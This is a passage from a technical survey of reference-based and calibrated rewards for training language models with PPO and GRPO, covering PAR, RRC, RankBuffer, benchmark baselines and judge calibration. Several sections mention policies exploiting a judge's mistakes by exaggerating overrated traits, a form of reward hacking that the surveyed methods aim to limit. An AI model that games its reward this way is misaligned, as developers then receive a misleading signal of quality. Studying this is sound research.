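Training on the raw reward ruined the model. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one policy trained this way wrote a meaningless string of technical and aerospace terms. Rescaling the reward to a range from 0 to 1 prevented most of the damage without any reference, so bounding the reward seems to account for most of the improvement. The further gain of 3.8 points under PAR is small enough that a second training run might change it.

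A bounded reward also needs to be centred well. Fu and colleagues got substantially worse results from applying the sigmoid to the raw reward, σ(s), than from PAR, even when PAR used only one reference. The zero point of s is arbitrary, so on some prompts every response may fall on a flat part of the curve. Centring s on the reward of a response from the starting model puts the policy's first responses near the middle of the curve, where the slope is greatest. Using ten references in PAR instead of one made little difference.

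Fu and colleagues suggest that bounding rewards helps because value models struggle to predict large, variable ones. They prove that the variance of the return, the discounted sum of rewards, is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. With their setting of γ = 0.999, this limit is one million, which is too loose to explain why bounding helps. A more useful limit is 0.25, the maximum variance of a score between 0 and 1.

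The comparison of training algorithms better supports this explanation. With advantage actor-critic (A2C), an older method that also uses a value model, the Gemma2-2B policy's win rate eventually fell to 0.40 on the raw reward but stayed near 0.74 with PAR. With GRPO, both versions remained stable. Results on other models were mixed. PAR reduced a late decline under GRPO for Llama-3.1-8B, which finished at 0.62 instead of 0.52, but Qwen3-4B did slightly better on the raw reward, at 0.84 against 0.81. GRPO already centres and rescales rewards, so only the curve of σ can make a difference.

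Even in PPO, PAR mostly made training more stable. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it did little to raise the win rate of the best version of the policy saved during training. It kept the policy good for longer, so the developers didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

### Taking the logarithm

The log-sigmoid in the table comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, who use log σ(s(candidate) − s(reference)) as the reward. They define a response as good if it would beat the reference, and want the policy to write each response with probability proportional to the starting model's probability of writing it times the probability that it is good. With a penalty for drift during training, the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by exp(reward/γ), where γ is now the strength of the penalty. If the reward is the log of the probability that a response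 is good, this factor becomes that probability raised to the power 1/γ.

Suppose two responses beat the reference with probabilities 0.99 and 0.999. If the reference is already good, a person would see little difference between them. With γ = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the probability of the second response relative to the first by about 10, while training on the log-sigmoid of the reward multiplies it by only 1.01.

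The plain probability, which *GRAM* and PAR use, gives the same factor of 1.01 here. The two rewards differ for responses that usually lose. Raising the chance of winning from 0.001 to 0.01 multiplies the relative likelihood by 10 with the log-sigmoid, but by only 1.01 with the plain probability. The log-sigmoid therefore still distinguishes between responses when a strong reference would make their plain probabilities nearly equal. In the three-candidate example with a reference at +3, the log-sigmoid rewards are −4.02, −3.05 and −2.13, and the GRPO advantages are −1.23, 0.02 and 1.21, almost the same as with the evenly matched reference.

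The drawback is that the reward has an upper limit but no lower limit, so one terrible response can receive a very large negative reward. This may be one reason the log-sigmoid did worse than PAR in the experiments by Fu and colleagues. In the experiments by Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, however, the log-sigmoid gave a higher win rate than the raw reward for any given amount of drift from the starting model. Their policies also had fewer of the habits that the reward model scored too highly, such as formatting answers as lists. They tried many penalty strengths, whereas Fu and colleagues used one weak penalty in their main comparison.

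Wang, Nagpal and colleagues also tested the log-sigmoid without centring, which is equivalent to using a reference with a reward of 0 on every prompt. This did worse than the raw reward. For helpfulness, they usually set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards on each prompt, estimated from 64 responses. A much lower reference would have flattened the reward too early in training, and a much higher one would have made the log-sigmoid nearly a straight line, with the same effect as the raw reward.

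### From one reference to a win rate

A score against a single reference depends on which reference the model writes. If the reference is equally likely to have quality −1 or 1, a candidate of quality 0 scores 0.73 against the weaker reference and 0.27 against the stronger one. Averaging the scores over many references from the same policy removes this randomness and gives the candidate's win rate against that policy.

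Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, call this average the "calibrated reward". Their version counts a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, according to which response has the higher reward:

C(y) = average over references z of [1 if s(y) > s(z), 0.5 if s(y) = s(z), 0 otherwise]

Apart from ties, the calibrated reward is the candidate's quantile among the policy's own responses, so a score of 0.9 means the candidate beats 90% of them. If the references come from the reference policy, the scores of that policy's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. A new policy's average calibrated reward is, by definition, its win rate against the reference policy, so maximising one maximises the other.

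Averaging the judge's probabilities gives a different number from counting wins. If the references' quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, counting wins gives the three candidates quantiles of 0.16, 0.50 and 0.84. Their average preference probabilities are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, because the judge is uncertain about each comparison. Doubling every difference in s would make the judge more confident and raise the strongest candidate's score against a single reference of quality 0 from 0.73 to 0.88, but the quantiles would stay the same because they depend only on the order of the responses.

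With few references, a count of wins is a rough estimate. A candidate with a true win rate of 0.70 scores either 0 or 1 against a single reference, with a standard deviation of 0.46. Eight references reduce this to 0.16, and a hundred to 0.05. Balashankar and colleagues give a guarantee that covers all possible responses to a prompt at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, no estimate from K references is off by more than

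√(log(2/δ) / (2K))

For K = 100, the value they used, all the estimates are within 0.14 of the true win rates with 95% probability. For K = 1, the formula gives a bound of 1.36, which is uninformative because the score can't exceed 1.

The error from an unusually strong or weak reference matters less in GRPO than its size suggests. All the candidates in a group are usually scored against the same reference, so an unusually strong one lowers all their scores together and a consistent judge still ranks them correctly. It still distorts the gaps between scores, and it removes the signal entirely if the verdicts are yes/no and every candidate loses. In PPO, the error enters the reward directly and makes a prompt look harder or easier than it is. Averaged over thousands of prompts, this may do little harm, which would fit the finding by Fu and colleagues that one reference was enough.

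Balashankar and colleagues also tested whether raw rewards could replace quantiles. They scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and compared the scores with the ranks. On most prompts the two differed considerably, and the size of the difference varied by prompt. On dialogues, PPO on the calibrated reward achieved better win rates than several other methods for the same drift from the reference policy, and on summaries it matched them. It performed about as well as a simplified version of GRPO that also used 100 responses per prompt. This is plausible because early in training a group of 100 candidates is nearly a sample from the reference policy. The paper's headline gains of 3–8% are for policies that generate several responses and keep the best or worst, and they required a further transformation of the reward.

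### Which kinds of calibration a reference can supply

With a reference, the reward can be a preference probability, which, unlike a raw reward, can be checked against how often people prefer the response to the reference. This makes calibration in the frequency sense possible, but the probabilities may still be wrong. PAR's scores, for instance, stopped tracking measured win rates above about 0.8.

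The score is nearly proportional to quality only when the candidate and reference are close in quality. For candidates within one point of the reference, the slope stays between 0.20 and 0.25. Taking the log-odds, log[r / (1 − r)], recovers the exact difference in s but also removes the bound that protected PPO.

Even s is an imperfect measure of quality. If 99% of people prefer a text to the same text with one typo, the Bradley–Terry model puts the two 4.6 points apart, although the improvement is tiny. When raters disagree, the model can represent the disagreement only by shrinking the gap, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out. A score of 0.50 may mean that two responses are equally good, or that half the raters strongly prefer one and half the other.

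Equal scores on two prompts mean equal quality only if the references are equally good. Averaging over many references doesn't guarantee that, because the policy that writes them is better at some prompts than at others. If one candidate has a win rate of 0.70 on an easy prompt and another has the same win rate on a hard one, both beat the same share of that policy's responses, but the candidate on the easy prompt may be a much better answer.

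## Choosing who writes the reference and whether it stays fixed

A reference separates candidates best when it is about as good as they are. At the start of training, a reference written by the policy is about as good as the candidates because the same model writes both. As the policy improves, developers have to decide whether the reference should improve with it.

### Moving and fixed references

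A moving reference, such as the greedy response in *GRAM*, comes from the current policy, so it stays evenly matched with the candidates. But the average score then no longer shows progress. If the policy samples both texts and the judge's scores for them sum to 1, the average is exactly 0.5 however good the policy becomes. With a greedy reference, the average can be a little above or below 0.5, because greedy responses may be better or worse than sampled ones.

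Rewards from comparisons within a group have the same limitation. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran repeated knockout tournaments among a policy's responses to each prompt and used the points as rewards. They warn that the reward curve can't show whether training has converged, because the opponents keep changing. They judged progress on a separate benchmark instead.

A fixed reference, such as a response from a frozen copy of the starting policy, gives a score that rises as the policy improves. It also takes less compute, since developers generate it only once. But the score eventually saturates. Once each candidate has a 95% chance of beating the reference, all eight candidates in a group win about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). With yes/no verdicts, those groups provide no training signal for GRPO because every candidate gets the same reward. With an evenly matched reference,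 all eight get the same verdict less than 1% of the time.

Developers can train against a moving reference and monitor progress with a fixed one. In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues saved the policy every 100 steps, compared its answers to 500 validation prompts with answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and kept the version that did best. They did this for every training method, including the one with a moving reference.

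Saturation can also be useful in PPO, where a bounded reward limits how much a policy gains by exploiting the judge's mistakes. If the reference is fixed, a policy that already beats it by a wide margin gains little by exaggerating a trait the judge overrates. A moving reference soon has the same trait, which returns the score to the steep part of the reward curve, where exaggerating the trait further increases the reward substantially again.

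### The moving-target argument

Wang and colleagues give a mathematical argument for fixed references. If the current policy writes the references, each update improves both the candidate responses and the references they are judged against, so a response can lose reward without getting worse. They split the gradient, the direction in which training changes the policy, into a "policy improvement" term and a "baseline drift" term. They argue that the drift term keeps changing the training target, which increases variance and instability.

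Writing out the average score shows what the drift term does. Let π(o) be the probability that the policy writes candidate o, π(a) the probability that it writes reference a, and p(o, a) the probability that the judge prefers o. The average score is

J = Σ π(o) π(a) p(o, a)

summed over all pairs of responses. Since p(o, a) + p(a, o) = 1, J equals 1/2 for every possible policy, and its full gradient is zero. The drift term is therefore exactly the negative of the improvement term. An algorithm that included both would learn nothing.

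PPO and GRPO updates include the improvement term but not the drift term, because they treat each reward as a constant and don't differentiate through the process that produced the reference. The only part of the argument that still applies is that each update trains the policy to beat its current version, which changes slightly from one update to the next.

This change of reference should do little harm in GRPO, because subtracting the group mean removes most of any shift in scores that affects the whole group. PPO is more vulnerable because its value model has to be updated as scores fall.

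Changing the reference during training is a more serious problem if the judge's preferences are circular. If the judge prefers style B to A, C to B and A to C, a policy could move from one style to the next and beat its previous version every time without improving. A fixed reference prevents this because each response keeps the same expected score throughout training.

### What the RRC experiment compared

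Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.1-8B policies with GRPO in groups of eight, using three kinds of reward. The baseline was the judge's probability that the candidate beats one greedy response from the current policy. The second reward counted how many of eight fixed responses from a reference policy the candidate beat, and the third counted wins against the other seven candidates. These are the results with an 8-billion-parameter judge and a policy that reasons before answering:

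| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability against one moving reference | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Wins against eight fixed references | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 |

The fixed references beat the moving one on every benchmark, but the two methods differ in the number of references, their source, and whether the reward is a probability or a count of verdicts. The within-group method helps to separate these differences. It has no fixed reference, since each candidate's seven opponents come from the current policy, yet it recovers most of the gain.

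It also does better than fixed references in some settings, as it did narrowly on AlpacaEval2 with the 3-billion-parameter judges. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B instead, fixed references scored 34.5% against 33.2% if the policy reasoned first, and 32.8% against 34.8% if it didn't. The choice of prompts alone could produce differences of one or two points, so these results give no clear evidence that keeping the references fixed improves the policy. A direct test would compare counting wins against eight fresh responses from the current policy with counting wins against eight frozen ones.

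Extra judge calls explain only part of the gain. When every method had the same number of calls, counting wins still beat majority voting against the single moving reference on both AlpacaEval2 and WildBench. On WildBench, voting scored 52.1, counting wins within the group scored 55.6, and counting wins against fixed references scored 56.8. The lead was much smaller on MATH-500, where the scores were 45.2, 45.6 and 46.4, respectively.

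Fixed references don't always require fewer judgments than comparing candidates with each other. For a group of eight candidates, comparing every pair takes 28 judgments, while comparing each candidate with eight references takes 64. References save judgments only if there are at most three of them. Even so, Wang and colleagues report that training took 10.6 hours with fixed references and 13.2 hours with comparisons within the group. They attribute the shorter time to the references being written in advance, but the within-group method has no references to write, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

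*Tournament-GRPO* gives further evidence that rewards can work without a fixed reference. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports. After two passes through the data, their best tournament setting scored 55.09 on Deep Research Bench, compared with 50.57 for a policy rewarded by comparing every pair and 50.71 for the best method that scored each report alone. But similar tournament settings gave very different results. In one design, three, four and eight tournaments per prompt gave scores of 46.04, 50.32 and 55.09, while in another they gave 47.81, 55.04 and 53.84. The score from the best of ten settings therefore probably overstates the benefit. The model that judged the tournaments also graded the benchmark, which may favour policies that learned to write what that model scores highly.

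### How many references

Counting wins against n references gives n + 1 possible scores. With eight references, the standard error is about 0.18 for a candidate with a true win rate of 50%. Candidates with true win rates of 50% and 70% are hard to tell apart, because the standard error of the difference between their measured win rates is 0.24 if the verdicts are independent, which is larger than the true difference of 0.20. Halving the error takes four times as many references.

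In *RRC*, more references led to better policies, but eight or sixteen gave most of the gain, and with 256 the results levelled off or fell slightly. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because it is hard to keep so many responses diverse. If a policy writes nearly the same text each time, a candidate tends to beat all the references or none, so eight references provide little more information than one.

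References of different quality also keep the score sensitive over a wider range. Against one reference of quality 0, the slope of the sigmoid falls from 0.25 for an evenly matched candidate to 0.05 for a candidate of quality 3. If the score is instead the average over three references of quality −3, 0 and 3, the slope stays between about 0.10 and 0.11 for all candidates from −3 to 3. The score is less sensitive in the middle but rises almost linearly with quality, so a set of references evenly spaced in quality can reduce the distortion that a single reference causes.

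### A ladder that grows with the policy

*RankBuffer* (2026) introduces a method that uses references in this way. For each prompt, it keeps a list of earlier responses ranked by quality. The judge reads the list and places each new candidate between two of the responses in a single judgment. If several candidates land in the same gap, the judge ranks them against one another. The method spaces rewards evenly from −1 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best.

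The list also changes during training. A candidate that is better than every reference becomes the new top reference, and one that is worse than all of them can become the new bottom reference. When three or more candidates fall in the gap between two references, the program adds a new reference in the middle. It drops inner references that have had no candidates next to them for three passes through the data.

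The experiments trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts from Nectar, a dataset that has seven ranked responses to each prompt. They included an outside re-run of the two *RRC* methods, with the seven Nectar responses as the fixed references. The scores are averages over four benchmarks:

| Reward | Average score | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|
| Each candidate scored alone (GRPO) | 53.06 | 31,374 |
| Wins against seven fixed Nectar responses | 51.61 | 218,914 |
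| Wins within the group | 57.71 | 104,028 |
| Ladder of Nectar responses, updated | 57.27 | 36,861 |
| Same ladder, frozen after the first of four passes | 55.01 | 36,227 |
| Ladder of the policy's own responses, updated | 55.34 | 28,378 |
| Same ladder, frozen after the first pass | 56.54 | 28,108 |

Here the fixed references did worse than no references, probably because the policy's responses became better than the references. Policy responses that had been added above the previous top rung made up 71% of the highest tenth of the updated ladders by the end of the first pass, and 82% by the fourth pass. A policy that regularly beats the best Nectar response will tend to beat all seven, and its candidates then get the same score. The fixed references in *RRC* came from a reference policy and were probably closer to the candidates in quality, so the two results don't contradict each other.

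The results with frozen ladders support this reading. Freezing lowered the score by 2.26 points when the ladder started from Nectar responses but raised it by 1.20 when the ladder started from the policy's own responses. References that start from the policy's own responses can apparently stay fixed without harm, at least over 200 training steps. As in *Tournament-GRPO*, the judge used for training also graded the benchmarks, and each setting has only one score, so differences of a point or two may not be meaningful.

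Varying the number of starting references had no consistent effect. With two, four and seven references, the scores were 56.10, 57.27 and 56.40 using Nectar responses, and 55.72, 55.34 and 57.24 using the policy's own responses. The text of the references mattered far more, as the AlpacaEval2 score fell from 82.80 to 51.93 when the judge saw only their labels and order.

Evenly spaced rewards never saturate, but they don't reflect how much the candidates differ. Eight nearly identical responses get the same spread of rewards as eight very different ones, so small errors by the judge become large differences in reward.

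### A stronger model

A reference written by a stronger model can set a high standard that the policy won't soon outgrow. But it may be too strong to compare directly with the policy's responses. In *QUEST*, the candidate lost to the teacher's report nearly every time. The reference can be more useful if the judge uses it as a guide when comparing two candidates.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested eleven open models as judges. They gave each one a GPT-4o response to the prompt and told it to use that response to check facts and compare quality. The judges agreed with human choices 79.1% of the time, compared with 73.7% under the researchers' own prompt without a reference. Weaker judges benefited more, with agreement rising from 72.3% to 77.5% for Llama-3-8B but only from 85.6% to 85.9% for Llama-3.1-70B.

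Much of the gain depended on the instructions. Under an older prompt with little guidance on using the reference, accuracy was 73.3% when the judge wrote the reference and 74.0% when GPT-4o wrote it. With the new instructions and references from the same model, it was 79.1%.

Shi and colleagues then used references in training. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, answered 60,000 prompts at a cost of about $40. The researchers first trained a Llama-3-8B policy to imitate these answers. The policy next wrote five responses to each prompt and judged all ten pairs itself, with the DeepSeek-V3 answer as a guide. The best and worst responses went into direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses without computing a reward for each one. These are the results, along with those from a second run in which the weaker GPT-4o-mini wrote the references:

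| Training | DeepSeek-V3: AlpacaEval | DeepSeek-V3: Arena-Hard | GPT-4o-mini: AlpacaEval | GPT-4o-mini: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 28.7 | 40.7 |
| Imitation, then DPO without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 42.6 | 41.7 |
| Imitation, then DPO with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 44.4 | 58.3 |

Showing the judge references written by DeepSeek-V3 added 5.6 points on AlpacaEval and 4.9 on Arena-Hard, while references written by GPT-4o-mini added 1.8 and 16.6. DeepSeek-V3, the stronger writer, led to much better AlpacaEval scores, but most of that advantage was already there after imitation, before any judging. References can therefore help a judge, but the experiment doesn't settle how strong their writer needs to be.

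### A person or a revision of the candidate

A human-written reference is independent of the policy and the judge, so it is less likely to share their blind spots. It is also expensive, and it stays fixed because rewriting thousands of responses every time the policy changes is impractical. Its usefulness depends on how many good answers the task allows.

*RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how human-written references affect a judge's agreement with human ratings. It used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. When GPT-4 judged translations, showing it a human translation raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.41. When it judged story endings, showing it a human-written ending lowered agreement from 0.24 to 0.18. A good ending can differ completely from the human-written one, and the judge may penalise it for that.

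One alternative is to have a language model revise the candidate and use the revision as the reference. The revision corrects mistakes but keeps the candidate's general approach, so differences between the two are more likely to concern quality. Agreement was 0.25 for story endings and 0.41 for translations. When the judge has to compare two candidates, the reviser improves one, chosen at random, with the other as guidance.

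The task in one test item was to name the word group to which "happy" and "joyful" belong. GPT-4's own answer was that they are synonyms. With this answer as the reference, the judge criticized both candidates for not mentioning synonyms and picked the worse one, "Happy -> Emotions". When the reference was revised to "Emotions", the judge picked the better candidate.

Over three sets of human preferences, GPT-4's accuracy averaged 74.9% without a reference, 76.4% with its own direct answer as the reference and 78.1% with a revision. The extra call to the model doesn't explain the gain over using no reference, since a majority vote over three judgments without a reference still did worse on all three sets. Direct answers did slightly better than revisions on LLMBar (79.9% against 79.0%), a test of precise instruction-following where often only one answer is right.

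These revisions serve as guides, but they would make poor opponents for the candidates. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model rate texts from 1 to 5, revisions averaged 4.75 and the originals about 3.2, so a candidate would usually lose to its own revision. Each candidate would also be compared with a different revision, so a bad response that the reviser failed to improve could score higher than a good one that it improved a lot. Subtracting the group mean in GRPO wouldn't correct this.

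### Baseline choice in benchmarks

Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard rank models by how often their answers beat those of one baseline model. Benchmark designers also have to choose a reference, and researchers have tested far more baselines in benchmarks than in training.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) ranked 20 models on AlpacaEval prompts, using each model in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same rank in every ranking. On average, 61% kept the same rank between any two rankings.

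One cause is circular, or non-transitive, preferences. In four sets of three models, GPT-4-Turbo gave circular or otherwise contradictory verdicts on 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo did so on 21% to 23%. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was highest when all three models were about equally good. This complicates the case for evenly matched references, which spread the scores out most but also get the least consistent verdicts. Asking the judge to reason first reduced its position bias but made circular preferences more common.

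When Xu and colleagues averaged results over all prompts and both orders of presentation, they found no three models where the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. They did find milder inconsistencies. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo should also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. It actually won 72% of the time.

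However, a perfectly consistent judge can produce such a mismatch if the models have different strengths. Suppose model A trails model B by 2 points on one prompt and leads by 2 on another, while B leads model C by 3 on the first prompt and trails by 1 on the second. A then leads C by 1 on both. The average win rates are 0.50 for A against B, 0.61 for B against C and 0.73 for A against C, but the formula predicts 0.61 for A against C from the other two rates. Some of the changes in rank may therefore reflect which prompts each baseline handles well rather than contradictions in the judge's preferences.

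Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the results. With a correction for length, this raised Kendall's τ with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.82 to 0.86. *RRC* uses a similar remedy in training, ranking the candidates to contradict as few of the judge's votes as possible. Without this step, the within-group method scored 0.6 points lower on AlpacaEval2 with the smaller judge and 1.9 points lower with the larger one.

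*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tried 22 models as the single baseline on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0 and compared each resulting ranking with one based on every pair of models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.96 for the best baseline, the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B, and 0.82 for the worst, o3, which was the strongest model in the set. The weakest models also made poor baselines.

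Saturation explains the pattern. The o3 baseline beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts couldn't be used to compare the others. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if they get different verdicts against the baseline. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61% with o3-mini, the highest share of any baseline. To detect that one model beats another on 55% of the informative prompts, a benchmark needs about 1,370 prompts with o3 and 1,010 with o3-mini, both more than Arena-Hard has.

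The researchers conclude that choosing a baseline matters about as much as choosing a judge. Agreement with human rankings differed by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst baselines, depending on the judge, and by 0.18 between the best and worst judges. But they tried 22 baselines and only five judges, and the best and worst of a larger set tend to be further apart.

They advise picking a baseline from the middle of the models under comparison and replacing it as the models improve. Ten prompts were enough to identify the uninformative baselines. Developers could run a similar check before training, which would take little compute, by sampling a few groups of candidates, scoring them against each possible reference, and counting how often the scores within a group differ. These differences matter more in training than in a benchmark because GRPO compares candidates on one prompt at a time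 and can't average out the effect of a bad reference over hundreds of prompts before using the score.

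## Testing and correcting the calibration of the score

A score can separate the candidates in a group and still be poorly calibrated. Calibration can mean that scores match how often people prefer the candidate, that equal scores mean equal quality on different prompts, or that differences in score match differences in quality. Each needs its own test, because a judge can pass one and fail the others.

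### Comparing scores with human choices

To test the first kind of calibration, developers collect candidates that the judge has scored against references, ask people which response in each pair is better, and group the pairs by score. Suppose they do this for 100 pairs:

| Judge's score | Pairs | Pairs where people preferred the candidate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 40 | 10 | 0.25 |
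| 0.50 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |

The reliability table shows that this judge is overconfident, since candidates it scores at 0.95 win only 75% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the score and the observed win rate, weighted by the number of pairs at each score. Here it is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.16.

A score can have a low ECE without being useful. People preferred the candidate in half of the 100 pairs, so a judge that gives every pair 0.50 has an ECE of zero but provides no training signal. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) therefore reports ECE but compares judges using measures such as the Brier score, the average of (r − y)², where r is the judge's score and y is 1 if people preferred the candidate and 0 if they didn't.

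Lower Brier scores are better. The judge in the table gets 0.232, and the judge that always answers 0.50 gets 0.250. Replacing each score with the observed rate in its row would give 0.200, so miscalibration accounts for 0.032 of the first judge's 0.232. The other 0.200 comes from the uncertainty that remains within each row.

A judge can't improve its expected Brier score by exaggerating. If the candidate's true chance of winning is q, the expected score is q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r², which is lowest when r = q. This makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. *RL-ARC* (2026), a method for training models to state how confident they are, adds the Brier score to the reward for correct answers, so a model gets the highest reward by being both accurate and appropriately confident.

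Small samples make these tables unreliable. With 40 pairs, an observed rate of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.07, and reducing that to 0.03 requires about 200 pairs per row. The pairs should also come from the current policy and the references used in training, because a judge that is well calibrated on a public benchmark may be badly calibrated on them.

The way developers combine human labels also affects the calibration test. Reflection AI has five people judge each pair and averages the labels of the three who agree most. If the labels were yes or no, this rule would turn a 3–2 split into a unanimous verdict. That may help identify the better response, but it would make a correct score of 0.60 look too low in a reliability table unless the table counted all five votes.

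### Equal quality and equal gaps

To test whether scores are comparable across prompts, developers need answers of known quality to several prompts. They can use answers that experts rated on a common scale, or insert the same number of similar errors into correct answers. Suppose that on each of three prompts there is a good answer of quality 1 and a weak one of quality −1, but the references differ in quality. A judge that follows the Bradley–Terry formula gives these scores:

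| | Reference of quality −1 | Reference of quality 0 | Reference of quality 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Weak answer | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

The good answer to the third prompt gets the same score as the weak answer to the second. The log-odds of the good and weak answers differ by 2 on every prompt, so the judge measures the same difference in quality each time, and the uneven references explain the equal scores. If the gap varied between prompts, the judge itself would be inconsistent, and better-matched references wouldn't fully solve the problem.

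The third test uses several versions of one answer, such as versions with zero to four important facts removed. If their qualities are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, a reference of quality 0 gives scores of 0.88, 0.73, 0.50, 0.27 and 0.12. The gaps are fairly even, between 0.15 and 0.23. A reference of quality 3 gives scores of 0.27, 0.12, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, and the gaps shrink from 0.15 to 0.01.

Both sets of scores rank the versions perfectly, so a rank correlation such as Kendall's τ is the same for both. The Pearson correlation between score and quality also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, and it is above 0.99 with the first reference and 0.91 with the second. Human ratings should be used to check that the versions are evenly spaced in quality, since the loss of one fact may matter much more to readers than the loss of another.

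### Why written reasoning pushes scores to the ends

When a judge reasons before it gives a label, the probability of "A" given only the prompt is

P(A) = Σ P(c) P(A | c)

where c stands for each piece of reasoning the judge could write. Suppose 70% of these texts would conclude that the first response is better, and the rest the opposite. P(A) is then about 0.70. But the program reads the label's probability after the judge has written one particular text, and a text that has just declared the first response better almost always continues with "A". The score is therefore close to 1 in 70% of runs and close to 0 in the others.

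If 70% of people also prefer the first response, a score of 0.70 has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while the score from a single run has 0.42. Averaging k independent runs gives 0.21 + 0.21/k, or about 0.24 with eight runs. Averaging can thus recover intermediate probabilities that a single run can't express, but it multiplies the compute needed for judging. It also can't correct a mistake that the judge makes in every run.

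Wang and colleagues measured this effect in *RRC*, where the judge put 42.3% of its probabilities below 0.1 and 46.0% above 0.9. Those scores would be calibrated only if the judge classified at least 85% of the responses correctly. The plain generative judge in *GRAM* reached only 80.0% on RewardBench, though on a different task. The *RRC* judge scored single responses, so its figures apply to reference-based scores only by analogy. The mechanism is the same in a comparison, but the share of extreme scores also depends on how well the candidates and references are matched.

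Leaving out the judge's written reasoning makes the label's probability more informative. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared taking the judge's most probable option with averaging the options weighted by their probabilities. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. With the average, judges did better without written reasoning in 30 of 40 cases.

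But reasoning can protect a judge from other errors. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for six biases, including position bias and a preference for longer answers. All six affected the model less when it reasoned first. Developers who remove the reasoning to get more varied scores should therefore recheck accuracy and bias as well as the spread of scores.

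### Label smoothing

Label smoothing discourages a judge from becoming certain during its own training. If "A" is the correct label and p is the probability the judge gives it, the usual loss is −log p, which keeps falling as p approaches 1. Wang and colleagues replaced it in *GRAM* with

L(p) = −(1 − ε) log p − ε log(1 − p)

and set ε to 0.1. The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero:

−(1 − ε)/p + ε/(1 − p) = 0, so p = 1 − ε = 0.9

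In terms of the judge's raw scores for the two tokens, Z_A and Z_B, the same loss is −log σ(Z_A − Z_B) + ε(Z_A − Z_B). The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second is a penalty on the gap between the two scores. With ε = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the gap is log 9, or about 2.2. Without the penalty, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

This calculation assumes that everyone agrees on the label. If a share q of people prefer the first response, the best probability is

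p = (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

A judge that reached this optimum would give 0.66 where 70% of people prefer the first response, and 0.90 where everyone does. Smoothing therefore makes an otherwise calibrated judge underconfident. Developers could undo this by computing (p − 0.1)/0.8, but only if the judge has learned the optimal probabilities.

The compression is also linear, so GRPO and the reward queue in *GRAM* both remove it when they standardise the scores. Any benefit to the policy must therefore come from smoothing's effect on an imperfectly trained judge. Most training pairs have a single label, so a judge can memorise the labels and become certain even where people would disagree. The smoothing penalty limits this overconfidence.

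In *GRAM*, smoothing alone raised the plain generative judge's accuracy on RewardBench from 80.0% to 80.7% with 8 billion parameters and from 78.8% to 79.0% with 3 billion. The policy's win rate after PPO rose from 6.75% to 8.82%. The larger gain after PPO would make sense if smoothing improved the size of the rewards more than their order, but none of these figures measures calibration, and each comes from one training run.

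Smoothing the final label can't restore the intermediate scores that a reasoning judge loses. If the judge's reasoning always settles the verdict, the smoothed scores will cluster around 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0.

### Fitting scores to labelled answers

Developers can also leave the judge as it is and correct its scores afterwards. Platt scaling uses two parameters:

r = σ(a · log[p / (1 − p)] + b)

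The parameter a stretches or shrinks the log-odds, and b shifts them. Developers choose the values that make a set of labelled outcomes most probable. For the judge in the reliability table, a = 0.37 and b = 0 turn a score of 0.95 into 0.75 and a score of 0.05 into 0.25, which corrects every row. If a pairwise judge sees both orders, b should normally be zero, because otherwise two responses' scores against each other would not sum to 1.

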